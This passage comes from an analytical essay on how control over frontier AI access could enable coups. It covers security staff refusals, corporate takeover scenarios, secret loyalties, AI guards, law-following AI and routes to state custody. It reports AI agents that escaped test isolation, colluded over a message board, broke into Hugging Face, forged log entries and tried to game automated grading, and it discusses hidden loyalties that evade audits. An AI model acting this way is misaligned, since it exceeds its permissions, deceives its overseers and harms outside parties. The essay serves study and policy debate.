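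Security can be the stated reason at each stage. Suppose a company trains a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. Its security team sensibly recommends limiting the model to a small group, since criminals would want it. The chief executive then asks for unrestricted, unmonitored access, saying that the checks slow his work or that the logs could create legal risk. A head of state or a general could make a similar demand, citing national security. By then most employees have lost their access for good reasons, and nobody monitors the people who still have it.

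Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access deeply, which would make theft harder but would also leave fewer people who could notice a leader misusing the system. Forethought accepts that some capabilities are too dangerous to publish, because each additional holder makes terrorists or a hostile state more likely to get them. It objects most strongly to exactly one person or body having them, because then nobody else can match that holder's capabilities.

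The forum post *The Coup That Arrived Early* argues that exclusive access is already here, because Anthropic withheld from the public a model, Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. This overstates the case, since Anthropic shared the model with a group of outside organisations and no single person had exclusive access. But the post is right that a few companies now decide who may use some of the most dangerous capabilities.

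The US government has gained a head start as well. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says that a recent executive order gives at least some parts of the government privileged access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. This lead would be worth more if AI progress sped up. Davidson has estimated a 40% chance that the first four months after AI fully automates AI research will bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. At that pace, a 30-day lead would be worth about nine months of progress at recent rates.

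### Whether one company could outmatch a state

Courts, police and soldiers could stop a chief executive who misused a frontier AI system, much as the legions stopped the Roman emperor Didius Julianus, unless the company had become stronger than the state.

Forethought cites a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ copies, which is between a million and ten billion. Each copy could work nearly five times as many hours a year as a person, so the company would have the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion workers. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. Because estimates for the brain vary so widely, the AI workforce could be anywhere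 from a quarter of that size to more than two thousand times it.

Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, points out that the leading companies have been within a few months of one another. If AI began to accelerate its own development, a lead that small could become an enormous gap in capability. The police and the army might then have to rely on one company's AI to protect them, even from that company. Or the company could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that would threaten the US military. The blog acknowledges that this argument depends on very fast progress.

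A company might also outgrow the state peacefully. Suppose it produces 1% of a country's output and doubles in size every year while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. After about seven years it would produce half of the country's output. Forethought notes that it could buy control over most of the country's resources without breaking any law. Antitrust cases often take years, and American law permits a monopoly that doesn't behave anti-competitively. No company that large has sustained such growth, and a government that saw it happening would have several years to change the law.

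Companies have sold governments tanks, ships and aircraft for generations, and Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms maker that had used its weapons to stage a coup. A coup would have needed the support of soldiers, who operate the weapons and are committed to the rule of law, and several rival suppliers would have had to conspire. Autonomous weapons from a single dominant AI developer would remove both obstacles.

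Even so, Davidson thinks a company might find the task technically impossible. Its general-purpose model would probably not control weapons directly, so the company would have to design hundreds of specialised systems that remained under its hidden control and get them past military reviewers already looking for Chinese sabotage.

In 2026 the state is clearly stronger than the AI companies. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported in June that investors might value AI companies less if the government could delay their most valuable products. An investor told Axios that the AI party "now has a hall monitor". No company seems to have a monopoly either, since Chinese models held several of the top places in the usage ranking on OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models. But usage is a poor measure of capability, and a company with a decisive lead might not sell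 its best model.

As long as the state can overrule a company, security staff only need to delay a leader or raise the alarm. If a company ever became more powerful than the state, they would have to stop the leader themselves, because nobody outside the company could.

### What a refusal can do

Forethought's example of an official refusing an unethical order is the Saturday Night Massacre. On 20 October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal and demanding Nixon's tape recordings. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. Robert Bork, next in line at the Justice Department, dismissed Cox that night.

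The refusals didn't save Cox's job, but the public learned from them that something was wrong. After an outcry, Nixon agreed within days to hand over tapes, and within two weeks the administration appointed another special prosecutor. Nixon resigned the following August.

Nixon got his way that night because he needed only one of several officials to comply. Suppose that each of *m* people would refuse an order with probability *r*, independently of the others. If any one of them can carry it out, the order succeeds with probability 1 − *r*ᵐ, since it fails only if they all refuse. If the order needs all of them, it succeeds with probability (1 − *r*)ᵐ. With three people who each have an even chance of refusing, the leader succeeds seven times out of eight if any one of them is enough, but only one time in eight if all three are needed.

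An access administrator's refusal would work in the same way. A chief executive might ask for unmonitored access to the strongest model when any one of three administrators could grant it. One refusal would only delay him, but he would have to ask someone else, and each additional person he asks could tell the board. If all three had to approve, one refusal would stop him, at least until he replaced that administrator or changed the rule.

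Forethought thinks employees would find it hard to stop a leader from getting exclusive access even if they wanted to. A leader can also choose whom to ask, so the refusals aren't independent, and a simple calculation that assumes they are makes the leader's task look harder than it is.

He may not need many people, either. Soldiers often refuse to take part in coups, but the study also cites two that succeeded with very few. In 1967, 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and in 1981 ten soldiers carried out the Ghanaian coup. A small group can succeed if the rest of the army fears bloodshed, doesn't know what is happening until too late, or simply fails to act.

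### A takeover with a few compliant employees

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has described how little agreement a chief executive might need from others. In its scenario, set in 2027, the head of a fictional company called OpenBrain wants to make the company's future models secretly loyal to him. He lacks the technical skill and doesn't dare ask his engineers, but he has an unmonitored model that can do the engineering.

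The company's security is the chief executive's main obstacle. AI monitors watch the development process and report anything suspicious to the security team and the alignment team, which works to make AI systems behave as intended. The chief executive needs to get some of these monitors and logs switched off and to gain access to certain databases and computing clusters. He already holds many of the permissions he needs and has quietly collected more over the previous month.

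He depends on other people for the access he lacks. The company has recently discovered Chinese spies, so he says he is running a confidential investigation into insider threats and asks "a few submissive employees" in security and alignment to grant him that access discreetly. They do so, and he never needs the agreement of the board, the engineers or the government.

An investigation is a good pretext because real ones also require secrecy, special access and obedience. An employee who asked colleagues about the request might alert a spy. The AI Futures Project also considers a version in which the chief security officer and the head of alignment knowingly join the plot. More conspirators would give the chief executive more help and leave fewer potential whistleblowers, though capable AI might make human allies unnecessary.

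The scenario assumes that one company has a commanding lead, that its chief executive is hungry for power, that the company can give its models the goals it wants, and that nobody can reliably check what those goals are. Members of the team estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator, given that AI systems themselves don't take over. These are personal guesses, not based on a statistical model or a record of similar events. Their estimates would be higher if they included takeovers by small groups.

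According to one comment on Forethought's study, anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI had goals of its own, it could take power instead. The chief executive would still have caused the disaster, but the condition would exclude it from the 2% to 20%.

Davidson puts the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a figure he described to AXRP as "very made up". He reasoned that a coup might require two uncertain steps, each with a probability of about 40%, which gives 16%. He added that the answer should perhaps be higher because either a company or a president could try. Such estimates show that people who study the subject take it seriously, but they are too rough to support finer comparisons.

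The scenario shows that security staff can be decisive by complying. The Praetorians who hailed Otho knew that they were making an emperor, whereas the employees at OpenBrain think they are helping to catch a spy. Yet the plan would have stalled if they had refused, unless the chief executive could have found other submissive employees with the same permissions. The AI Futures Project says that a more mature company would have applied least privilege to the chief executive too and required several people to authorise access.

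### What makes refusal likely

A clear legal duty would help, because it would let an employee refuse a leader's order by appealing to the law. Davidson told AXRP that American military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to feel the same. An access administrator has sworn no oath comparable to theirs, and the job usually consists of carrying out other people's instructions.

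The duty also has to be specific. A rule against helping with a coup is of little use to an administrator asked to change four permissions. A leader can offer a legal justification, as coup plotters usually do, and he may be entitled to most of what he asks for. An administrator could more easily apply a rule that nobody may switch off the logs for a certain class of model without the board's written approval, because that only requires checking whether the chief executive has the document.

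The administrator then needs someone to tell, and if the head of security has joined the plot, the normal reporting line leads to the plotters. A second line, to a board committee or an outside body, avoids them, provided that the leader can't abolish it. Companies do reorganise safety teams, for example. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had divided the team's work among existing groups. OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team and said that the research leaders in these areas all reported to its head of safety. These employees assess models and don't control access to them, and there is no sign that the change was meant to silence anyone. But on both accounts, the company decides whom they report to.

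Refusing is also easier for someone who knows what colleagues have been asked to do. Davidson told AXRP that military plotters sometimes call the senior officers together and announce that everyone present has agreed to a coup. Each officer who stays silent makes the claim more believable to the rest. OpenBrain's chief executive does something similar by keeping people apart. Each employee sees only one odd request, while someone who saw them all might recognise that the chief executive was disabling the company's oversight of him.

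Davidson suggests that employees decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle, and look for positive confirmation that nobody is training a model to serve the company's leaders. Deciding early is useful when a leader's requests grow gradually, because someone who has already granted several small exceptions will find it awkward to explain why the next one is unacceptable.

Finally, people who refuse may lose their jobs. Most employees in the United States can be dismissed at any time, for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid, and security staff are not exempt. Zafar, in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had dismissed members of its insider-risk team. This shows that the investigators depend on the company they investigate, though it isn't evidence of retaliation.

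Protection from dismissal usually means that a whistleblower can get compensation or the job back later. This may be too late in a dispute over access, because the leader can dismiss an administrator who refuses and give the same permissions to someone more obedient that afternoon. An administrator who refuses might therefore do more good by staying in the job than by resigning as Richardson did. A rule that froze the disputed permissions until an outsider had reviewed them might also be more useful than a later settlement.

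### Staff who refuse for their own reasons

Security staff who can refuse their leader's orders can also use that power for their own ends. They could block a legitimate order because they want more money, dislike a new chief executive or are protecting a friend from investigation. They may also believe their disobedience is justified, as the Turkish commanders at Samarra presumably did when they disobeyed caliphs. If nobody can overrule the security team, the company faces the same danger from the team that it used to face from its leaders.

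Davidson accepts part of this. He told AXRP that he supports whistleblowing but is nervous about employees secretly altering a model's training to stop someone else from giving it a hidden loyalty. He thinks this is too similar to what it is meant to prevent, and that all such tampering should be taboo. When employees refuse openly, other people can judge whether they were right without having to trust someone who acted in secret.

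The best reply is that the power to block a model's use is less dangerous than the power to operate the model. An administrator who stops everyone from using a model cannot use it to design weapons or break into computers. The company loses money and time, but it can usually replace the administrator, and customers can switch to another company's model. A leader who has sole use of the strongest system can use it to become harder to remove.

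Suppose that refusing a legitimate order does harm *c*, obeying an illegitimate one does harm *L*, and the order is illegitimate with probability *p*. Refusing is better when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (*c* + *L*). If *L* is 99 times as large as *c*, staff should refuse whenever the chance of abuse is above 1%. They would turn down many reasonable requests, and the company would soon get rid of them. But a refusal that lasts only until a board member has checked the order does much less harm than a permanent one, so staff could use it much more often.

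The reply is weaker when someone threatens to destroy the only key, or when people depend on the system from hour to hour, for example to defend a power grid against a cyberattack. It also fails if staff can block one claimant and let in another, because they are then choosing who operates the system, as the Praetorians chose who ruled. Some staff, such as identity and key administrators, may be able to do both. A company that relied on them to refuse its chief executive would also need other people who could block them.

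## The view that AI will take over the guards' work

Some people expect AI to end leaders' dependence on human guards. They think that once AI systems can review access requests, watch the logs and investigate staff as well as people do, leaders won't need human guards, who will then lose their influence over who rules. Without such systems, a leader can only replace guards with other people, who may also disobey. The Roman emperor Severus could replace the Praetorians only with other soldiers, and 24 years later the new guard's prefect had Severus's son murdered. Similarly, if a chief executive dismisses an administrator for refusing an order, the next administrator may refuse too.

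Forethought's 2025 study of AI-enabled coups argues that AI could take over the work of soldiers, officials and employees. Extending that argument to an AI company's security staff is a small inference, since they already do much of their work on computers.

### Singular loyalty

An AI workforce has singular loyalty when it openly obeys one person or a small group. No leader has ever had such a workforce. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out his decrees and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, leave or ask for something in return, which limits what he can do.

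Automation removes the limit in stages. At first a leader replaces people whose work AI does better or more cheaply, and he may have no political motive. After that, anyone who refuses an order is easy to replace. Strikes and civil disobedience lose much of their force because the work continues without the strikers. Forethought adds that a leader with a loyal AI workforce could replace even the people who helped him seize power. An officer who brought over the troops, or an administrator who handed over the keys, would normally expect a reward and could later help a rival. Supporters who foresaw being replaced would have a good reason not to help him.

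The price of a guard's support depends on how much it improves a claimant's chance of ruling, so the price would fall long before the guard disappeared. If a claimant has a 70% chance with the guard's support and a 10% chance without it, he should be willing to pay up to 60% of what ruling is worth to him. If AI raises his chance without the guard to 65%, he should be willing to pay only up to 5%.

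Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to become slavishly loyal by default. Governments and armed forces will face pressure to use systems that follow the law. But leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient systems, and they already have the authority to ask for them. In one of the study's examples, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction, after managers reject further ethical limits as bad for productivity. In another, an army buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when they conflict. A war or a pandemic would make such decisions easier to defend.

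A leader might also hold back because his successor would inherit the obedient workforce and might use it against him. Forethought cites George Washington, who declined to seek a third term, as a sign that leaders sometimes accept limits to prevent later tyranny. This is less reassuring if a leader doesn't expect a successor.

### Influence passes to whoever instructs the AI

Suppose a company has 40 people who approve access, read logs and investigate suspicious behaviour, and it gives their work to an AI system. When an engineer asks to use a new model, the system compares the request with the engineer's project and past conduct, then grants or refuses it. None of the 40 can now approve a friend's request as a favour or stall one from the chief executive. But somebody wrote the system's instructions, decided how unusual a log entry must be for the system to raise an alarm, and can retrain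 the system if they dislike its decisions.

That person can do with one edit what used to take the cooperation of several colleagues. For example, they could write in the instructions that the board has already approved all requests from the chief executive's office. Suspicious requests would no longer need an administrator's agreement, so administrators could not refuse them or warn the board. Human influence over access would be concentrated in the few people who maintain the system. A leader without technical skills would depend heavily on them, at least until he could get another AI system to make the changes.

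An AI system's instructions and surrounding software can greatly change its behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how readily a model would attack computer infrastructure during a hacking exercise. The rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. The test concerned hacking, not loyalty. OpenAI also changed the instructions and software together, so the effect of the instructions alone is unknown. Anyone who can install such limits can presumably also remove them.

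Requiring several approvals would also be less useful if the guards were AIs. A leader who needs approval from three independent administrators, each with a one in two chance of agreeing, has a one in eight chance of success. Three copies of the same model, given the same instructions and the same request, will tend to make the same decision. If they always do, the leader's chance rises to one in two. He could improve it further by testing differently worded requests on a private copy of the model until he found one that worked.

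Copies would make things harder for him if he needed only one approval. His chance would again be one in two, compared with seven in eight if he could ask independent people one by one.

### What developers have automated by 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. OpenAI's account of its response to the break-in contains some of the best public evidence of how far a developer has automated security work.

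OpenAI already had AI monitors that read its models' chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. They covered many of the company's main training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For its stronger Astra models, it requires monitoring of all tool use.

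When a monitor at OpenAI detects dangerous behaviour, an automated alert goes to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. People still make the decision, but the rule gives more weight to the AI monitor's judgement, because staff are expected to pause the activity if they remain unsure. OpenAI's eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, but it gives no date for this.

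These monitors mostly watch other AI systems. OpenAI used its models to help trace the recorder hidden in its conference room, but human staff ran that investigation and decided what to do. No leading developer appears to have said publicly that AI decides who may access its model weights or which employees to suspend. As far as outsiders can tell, people still do the parts of the job that would matter most in a leadership dispute, and the view that AI will take over those parts is a forecast.

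The July incident strengthens the commercial case for more automation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made this estimate after studying the incident and improving its monitoring with hindsight.

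AI reviewers are also fallible. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that the investigators had six days on site to read more than a thousand very long records. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they later found tampering that the agents had missed. A company that automates its log-watching would have the same difficulty every day, and its leader could later blame a suspicious gap on a mistake by the AI.

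### Secret loyalty

Singular loyalty is open, so a board member could see whom the access system obeyed by reading its instructions. Secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately built into an AI system, to serve someone other than its apparent users. An access system secretly loyal to the chief executive would appear to serve the company.

A backdoor is simpler than a secret loyalty. It makes a model do a specific thing when a trigger appears, for example approve any request that contains a certain code word. An AI system with a secret loyalty would work out what helped its hidden master. It might approve requests from his allies, overlook gaps in his logs and recommend investigations of his rivals, even in situations nobody had planned for. An inspector could deal with the backdoor by finding and removing the code word, but a secret loyalty has no single trigger to find.

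In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. The training would take a lot of technical work, and the deception that developers could train into a model at the time was basic and easy to discover. Forethought expects this to change if AI takes over AI research. A chief executive with sole use of the best research systems could have them build in the loyalty, and each disloyal generation of models could then help build the next. Forethought also names senior employees, government officials and foreign states as possible culprits. Security staff who helped build their own replacements might therefore keep their influence after losing their jobs.

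In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied small open models deliberately made disloyal. They found that testing the models from outside detected little, while inspecting the training data worked better. But a company controls who sees its training data, and an executive with something to hide could refuse outsiders access on grounds of security or trade secrecy. Forethought adds that outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they were auditing. Detection methods will also improve, so people hiding a loyalty may not stay ahead.

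### AI guards that are loyal to nobody

The argument so far depends on a leader being able to make AI systems loyal to him, openly or secretly. If he can't, he may replace human guards who sometimes refuse orders with AI systems whose behaviour he can't predict, and he would have fewer people left to stop those systems.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum published in June by the testing organisation Apollo Research, urges the US government to treat AI models in sensitive work as possible insider threats. An insider threat requires authorised access and an action that causes harm, whether or not the harm is intended. AI models already have the access. The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, runs them on classified networks, and its own AI platform has passed 1.3 million users. Yet most of the government's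 rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes based on them may not cover AI.

The memorandum lists things that models have done in research settings, including sabotage, blackmail, lying about their actions and secretly gaining unauthorised access. It sets these beside human cases, including that of Terry Childs, a network engineer who denied San Francisco administrative control over parts of its own network. An AI system that managed accounts could, in principle, do the same to a company. The memorandum acknowledges that models that misbehave in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour may not do so in real use. It recommends testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously and having a clear procedure for withdrawing their access.

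Pistillo and colleagues also count whistleblowing as a risk, by which they mean a model reporting information without telling its developer or the organisation using it. This makes sense for an agency with classified files. But if security staff are supposed to be a check on their leader, they sometimes have to report him. Training an AI guard never to report anything without its leader's approval would make leaks less likely, but it would also bring the system closer to singular loyalty.

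The July incident is the best evidence so far that AI agents can act together against their operator's wishes outside an experiment designed to make them do so. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, and each was supposed to work alone. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found ways to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and divided up the work. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They gained high-level access to its systems and took a limited amount of private data before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

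No human had told them to do this, and they do not seem to have been seeking power. Most were stuck on unsolvable exercises and were looking for ways to cheat the automated marking. They had misunderstood how the marking worked, so according to OpenAI the effort did not improve their scores.

For a leader considering AI guards, the way the agents treated authority may be more worrying than the hacking. One agent hesitated because its instructions covered only the exercise, not Hugging Face. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. It had no authority to give permission, but the first agent took the post as permission and carried on. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than nine in ten soon joined in. Similar models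 with similar tasks had mostly made the same choice.

The agents also interfered with the records of their actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 records it examined. All the false entries it noticed were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated marking, not people. But an investigator who suspects an AI guard will depend on this kind of record.

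These agents were not guards, and OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Its staff eventually stopped the tests and locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. The incident therefore shows that a leading developer could lose track of its own agents for days, but not that a carefully trained access system would rebel. A cautious leader would keep human staff who could switch off his AI guards, and he could not automate away their power to block him.

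But leaders may not be cautious. A rival who automates first could gain speed and save money, and a leader who already distrusts his staff might consider an unpredictable machine the smaller risk. Forethought thinks a coup using AI systems that only appeared loyal might succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves.

### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

A guard is dangerous if it obeys only its leader or if it obeys nobody. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in high-stakes work, above all in government, should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. Such an agent would refuse an order to commit a crime or violate the constitution, and would not use illegal means to carry out a lawful order. The paper calls loyal agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

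Earlier proposals for law-abiding machines usually involved translating a few rules into code, which works badly for laws that depend on judgement. O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that current models can already read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language with some reliability, and that future agents could also follow changes in the law and ask lawyers about hard cases. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents and to require developers to design agents that meet them.

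O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before trusting them with official power. They focus on government because suing or prosecuting officials afterwards often fails, since legal immunities protect many of them. Human officials also have personal reasons to stay within the law, such as fear of prison or disgrace. AI agents would lack these reasons unless somebody designed in a substitute.

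If this worked, it would restore the possibility of refusal that automation removes. Nobody could threaten an access system with dismissal, and it could apply the same standard to the chief executive as to a junior engineer. But a leader who could retrain the system could remove that standard, so the protection depends on who controls the training.

Much of what a power-seeking leader needs is also legal. A chief executive who asks for sole use of the company's best model, or for a shorter list of people with access to the weights, usually breaks no law, so a law-following access system would grant the request. In Forethought's example, a system that follows every legal instruction replaces the engineers, and Forethought expects it to carry out legal but unethical instructions that could help with a coup later. Company rules could fill part of the gap by requiring the board's approval for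 such requests, if the AI system treated those rules as binding too.

*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of more than 40 scholars who looked for weaknesses in the idea of law-following AI. To decide whether an action is legal, an agent may have to predict how a court would rule. Its designers must choose whether it follows a law's literal words or its purpose. They must also choose how strictly it obeys, because people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support. An access system that refused whenever it had the slightest legal doubt would soon stop ordinary work.

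### When the law doesn't settle who is in charge

The workshop report mentions that law has an important advantage over morality as a guide for AI, because the law has established procedures for resolving disagreements about what it means. In a disputed succession, these procedures may be too slow, or the claimants may dispute them too. Forethought asks what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis when authorities disagree about what is legal, and leaves the question open.

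Suppose a chief executive and a board each order the AI access system to lock the other out, and the system estimates a 60% chance that the board met validly. If it obeys the board, it has a 40% chance of enforcing an unlawful order. If it changes nothing until a court rules, whoever already has access keeps it and may copy the weights in the meantime. If it suspends everyone's access, the company loses the use of its own model. Each choice helps one side, and instructing the system to follow the law does not determine which one it should make.

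Human administrators would be just as unsure, but they can phone a lawyer they trust, talk to people who were at the board meeting and notice that someone is lying. An AI system may see only the records it receives. Forethought warns that AI systems will by default have less context than people and be easier to fool, and that someone could give them false information about recent events or retrain them on false claims. The chief executive's side might therefore focus on altering the minutes before the system read them. If copies of one model controlled every account, they would probably all reach the same wrong conclusion, and no colleague would object and slow them down.

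A company could reduce the problem by writing down in advance what the system must do in a dispute over authority. For example, once either side formally disputes the other's authority, the system could stop anyone from changing senior accounts or copying weights until a named arbitrator decides. This resembles the Swiss Guard's oath to obey the College of Cardinals when there is no pope. The rule works only if both sides accepted the arbitrator before the dispute and neither can edit the rule afterwards.

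For a country this is harder, because two claimants to the presidency may each have a court or a legislature on their side. Rome in AD 41 had no law on who should succeed a murdered emperor, so even a guard determined to obey the law could not have known whether to side with Claudius or the Senate. An AI guard in that position would follow its designers' instructions for doubtful cases. If they had told it to obey whoever was in office, they would have favoured the incumbent in every future dispute, possibly years before anyone knew who the claimants would be.

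## The view that state security services will hold control

A company's guards, whether people or AI systems, cannot keep out a determined state. A government has soldiers and police, decides who may see secret material, and can legally order a company to stop selling a product. Some people conclude that company guards will matter only until officials decide that frontier AI is too important for a company to guard. From then on, government security officers would decide who had access to it, whatever the board and the chief executive wanted.

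The state could gain this power without taking ownership of a company or its assets (nationalisation). One way is securitisation, which in security studies means treating an issue as a threat so urgent that a small circle of officials can decide it with little public debate. RUSI argues that the US government is already securitising access to frontier models.

### The case for a government project

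In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) argue for a state-backed project to build superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than people at every task. Their firm, Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence officers, constitutional lawyers and researchers at the leading companies.

Their main worry is theft. They think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. When a company comes close to superintelligence, China might steal the model and sabotage the company's work before it can finish. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two flaws that together would have let someone steal the company's most valuable weights unnoticed. He said others had warned the security team and managers, who left the flaws unfixed for months.

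They also worry about sabotage. Special forces veterans who toured a data centre described a $20,000 to $30,000 attack that could disable a $2 billion site for at least six months. Unlike a government, a company doesn't know all the methods that foreign intelligence services use and can't threaten to retaliate. But much of this evidence is anonymous or redacted, so outsiders can't check it.

Harris and Harris don't want civil servants to run the research. Most of the specialists they asked, including some inside the government, thought the government would do it badly. Harris and Harris suggest that companies do the technical work while one department, probably the Department of Energy, supervises the project and closely monitors its security, its control of the AI and its chain of command. Officials could therefore gain custody of the AI even if every researcher stayed on a company's payroll.

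### Control by small steps

In his 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Leicht also expects the state to take control, but he fears the result. He argues that modern states have nearly always absorbed powerful new weapons and surveillance tools. They failed to control encryption in the 1990s because it was so hard to contain, but AI is easier to control because it depends on huge data centres, nervous investors and the government's goodwill. A state with the strongest AI could also use it to watch who was buying chips and training models, which would help it stay in control.

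In Leicht's account, officials first say they would like to be involved in security decisions. Companies agree, partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own models alarm them. He says the administration stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to Mythos Preview and told OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models temporarily, although no law required either company to obey.

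Leicht expects the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, to become especially powerful. If the NSA sees each new model before release, it could punish a company without formally refusing anything, by running its tests slowly or returning calls a few days late. For a company three months ahead of its rivals, a four-week delay would use up about a third of its lead.

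Secrecy would then strengthen the agencies further, because once they classify the important information, they can argue that only they know enough to make the next decision. The account of the private requests comes from Leicht, a commentator. He concedes that officials often partly reverse their interventions, but thinks that some part of each one usually remains in place.

### Six routes to state custody

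Officials could gain custody in at least six ways. The table describes American law and, for data centres, the arrangement that Harris and Harris suggest.

| Route | Who gains a power to block | Who can overrule that official |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearances | The agency official who grants or withdraws them | The agency's appeal panel; courts on narrow grounds |
| Guarded government data centres | The head of security at the site | The energy secretary and the president; Congress through the budget |
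| Procurement terms | The defence secretary | The president; a court, if the supplier sues |
| Export controls | The commerce secretary | The president; Congress; courts on narrow grounds |
| Defense Production Act | The department head to whom the president delegates the power | The president; Congress; the courts |
| Full centralisation | The head of the project | The president; Congress; the courts |

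If a frontier system were classified, even the company's key administrators would need clearances. Where two of three officers must approve changes to senior accounts, an official could block every change by withdrawing two of their clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal workers' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. Judges have also been reluctant to review those reasons, though they may hear a claim that a denial violated the Constitution.

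Harris and Harris think ordinary clearances take too long. They want private firms to do the checks, which would cover relatives' locations and travel histories, and the government to certify the results. Monitoring would continue afterwards, and staff would hand over their own phones and laptops for review. A senior researcher told them that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad, so a strict official could exclude much of the workforce. They also want an executive order to let companies dismiss people who fail the checks without being sued. This would remove one way for a court to overrule the official, though it is doubtful whether a president could cancel employees' legal rights by order.

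Harris and Harris propose building new data centres far from cities, where they would be harder for spies to watch, and staffing them with contractors who have security clearances. Intelligence specialists warned Harris and Harris against spreading one computing cluster over several states, because the links between the sites would be too vulnerable. Guards at a single national site could lock everyone else out of the main system at once, unlike company guards who control only one of several copies.

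The defence secretary can refuse to buy a model unless the supplier accepts his terms, but this normally gives him no say over anyone else's use of the model. He has more influence if he labels the supplier a risk to the military supply chain, because other contractors may then avoid that supplier.

Export controls can apply within a company because American rules count releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export. The commerce secretary can therefore restrict which employees may work with it. In 2018 Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agencies' actions. It is less clear whether a customer abroad who only sends questions to a model on an American server receives an export. Earlier official guidance on cloud computing distinguished using software remotely from obtaining a copy.

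The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put contracts needed for national defence ahead of other work. He could use it to obtain computing power, or to get the government priority access to a model already on sale. It is doubtful whether he could make a company hand over its weights, or build a version of its model without the usual limits. In 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order under the act that made developers report on their largest training runs, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Leicht thinks a president could combine the act with export rules to turn an AI company into something close to a government body, though he doesn't analyse the law. Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it.

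Full centralisation would bring the leading companies' models, computers and staff into one government-led project. President Harry Truman tried something similar in April 1952, when he ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority, and the owners got their mills back. A president who seized an AI company without the consent of Congress would face that precedent. But even if a court ordered the government to return the company, officials could keep a copy of its model weights.

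Cost is another obstacle to centralisation. Harris and Harris note that the largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. They therefore prefer a partnership in which private investors share the returns.

### What the government did in 2026

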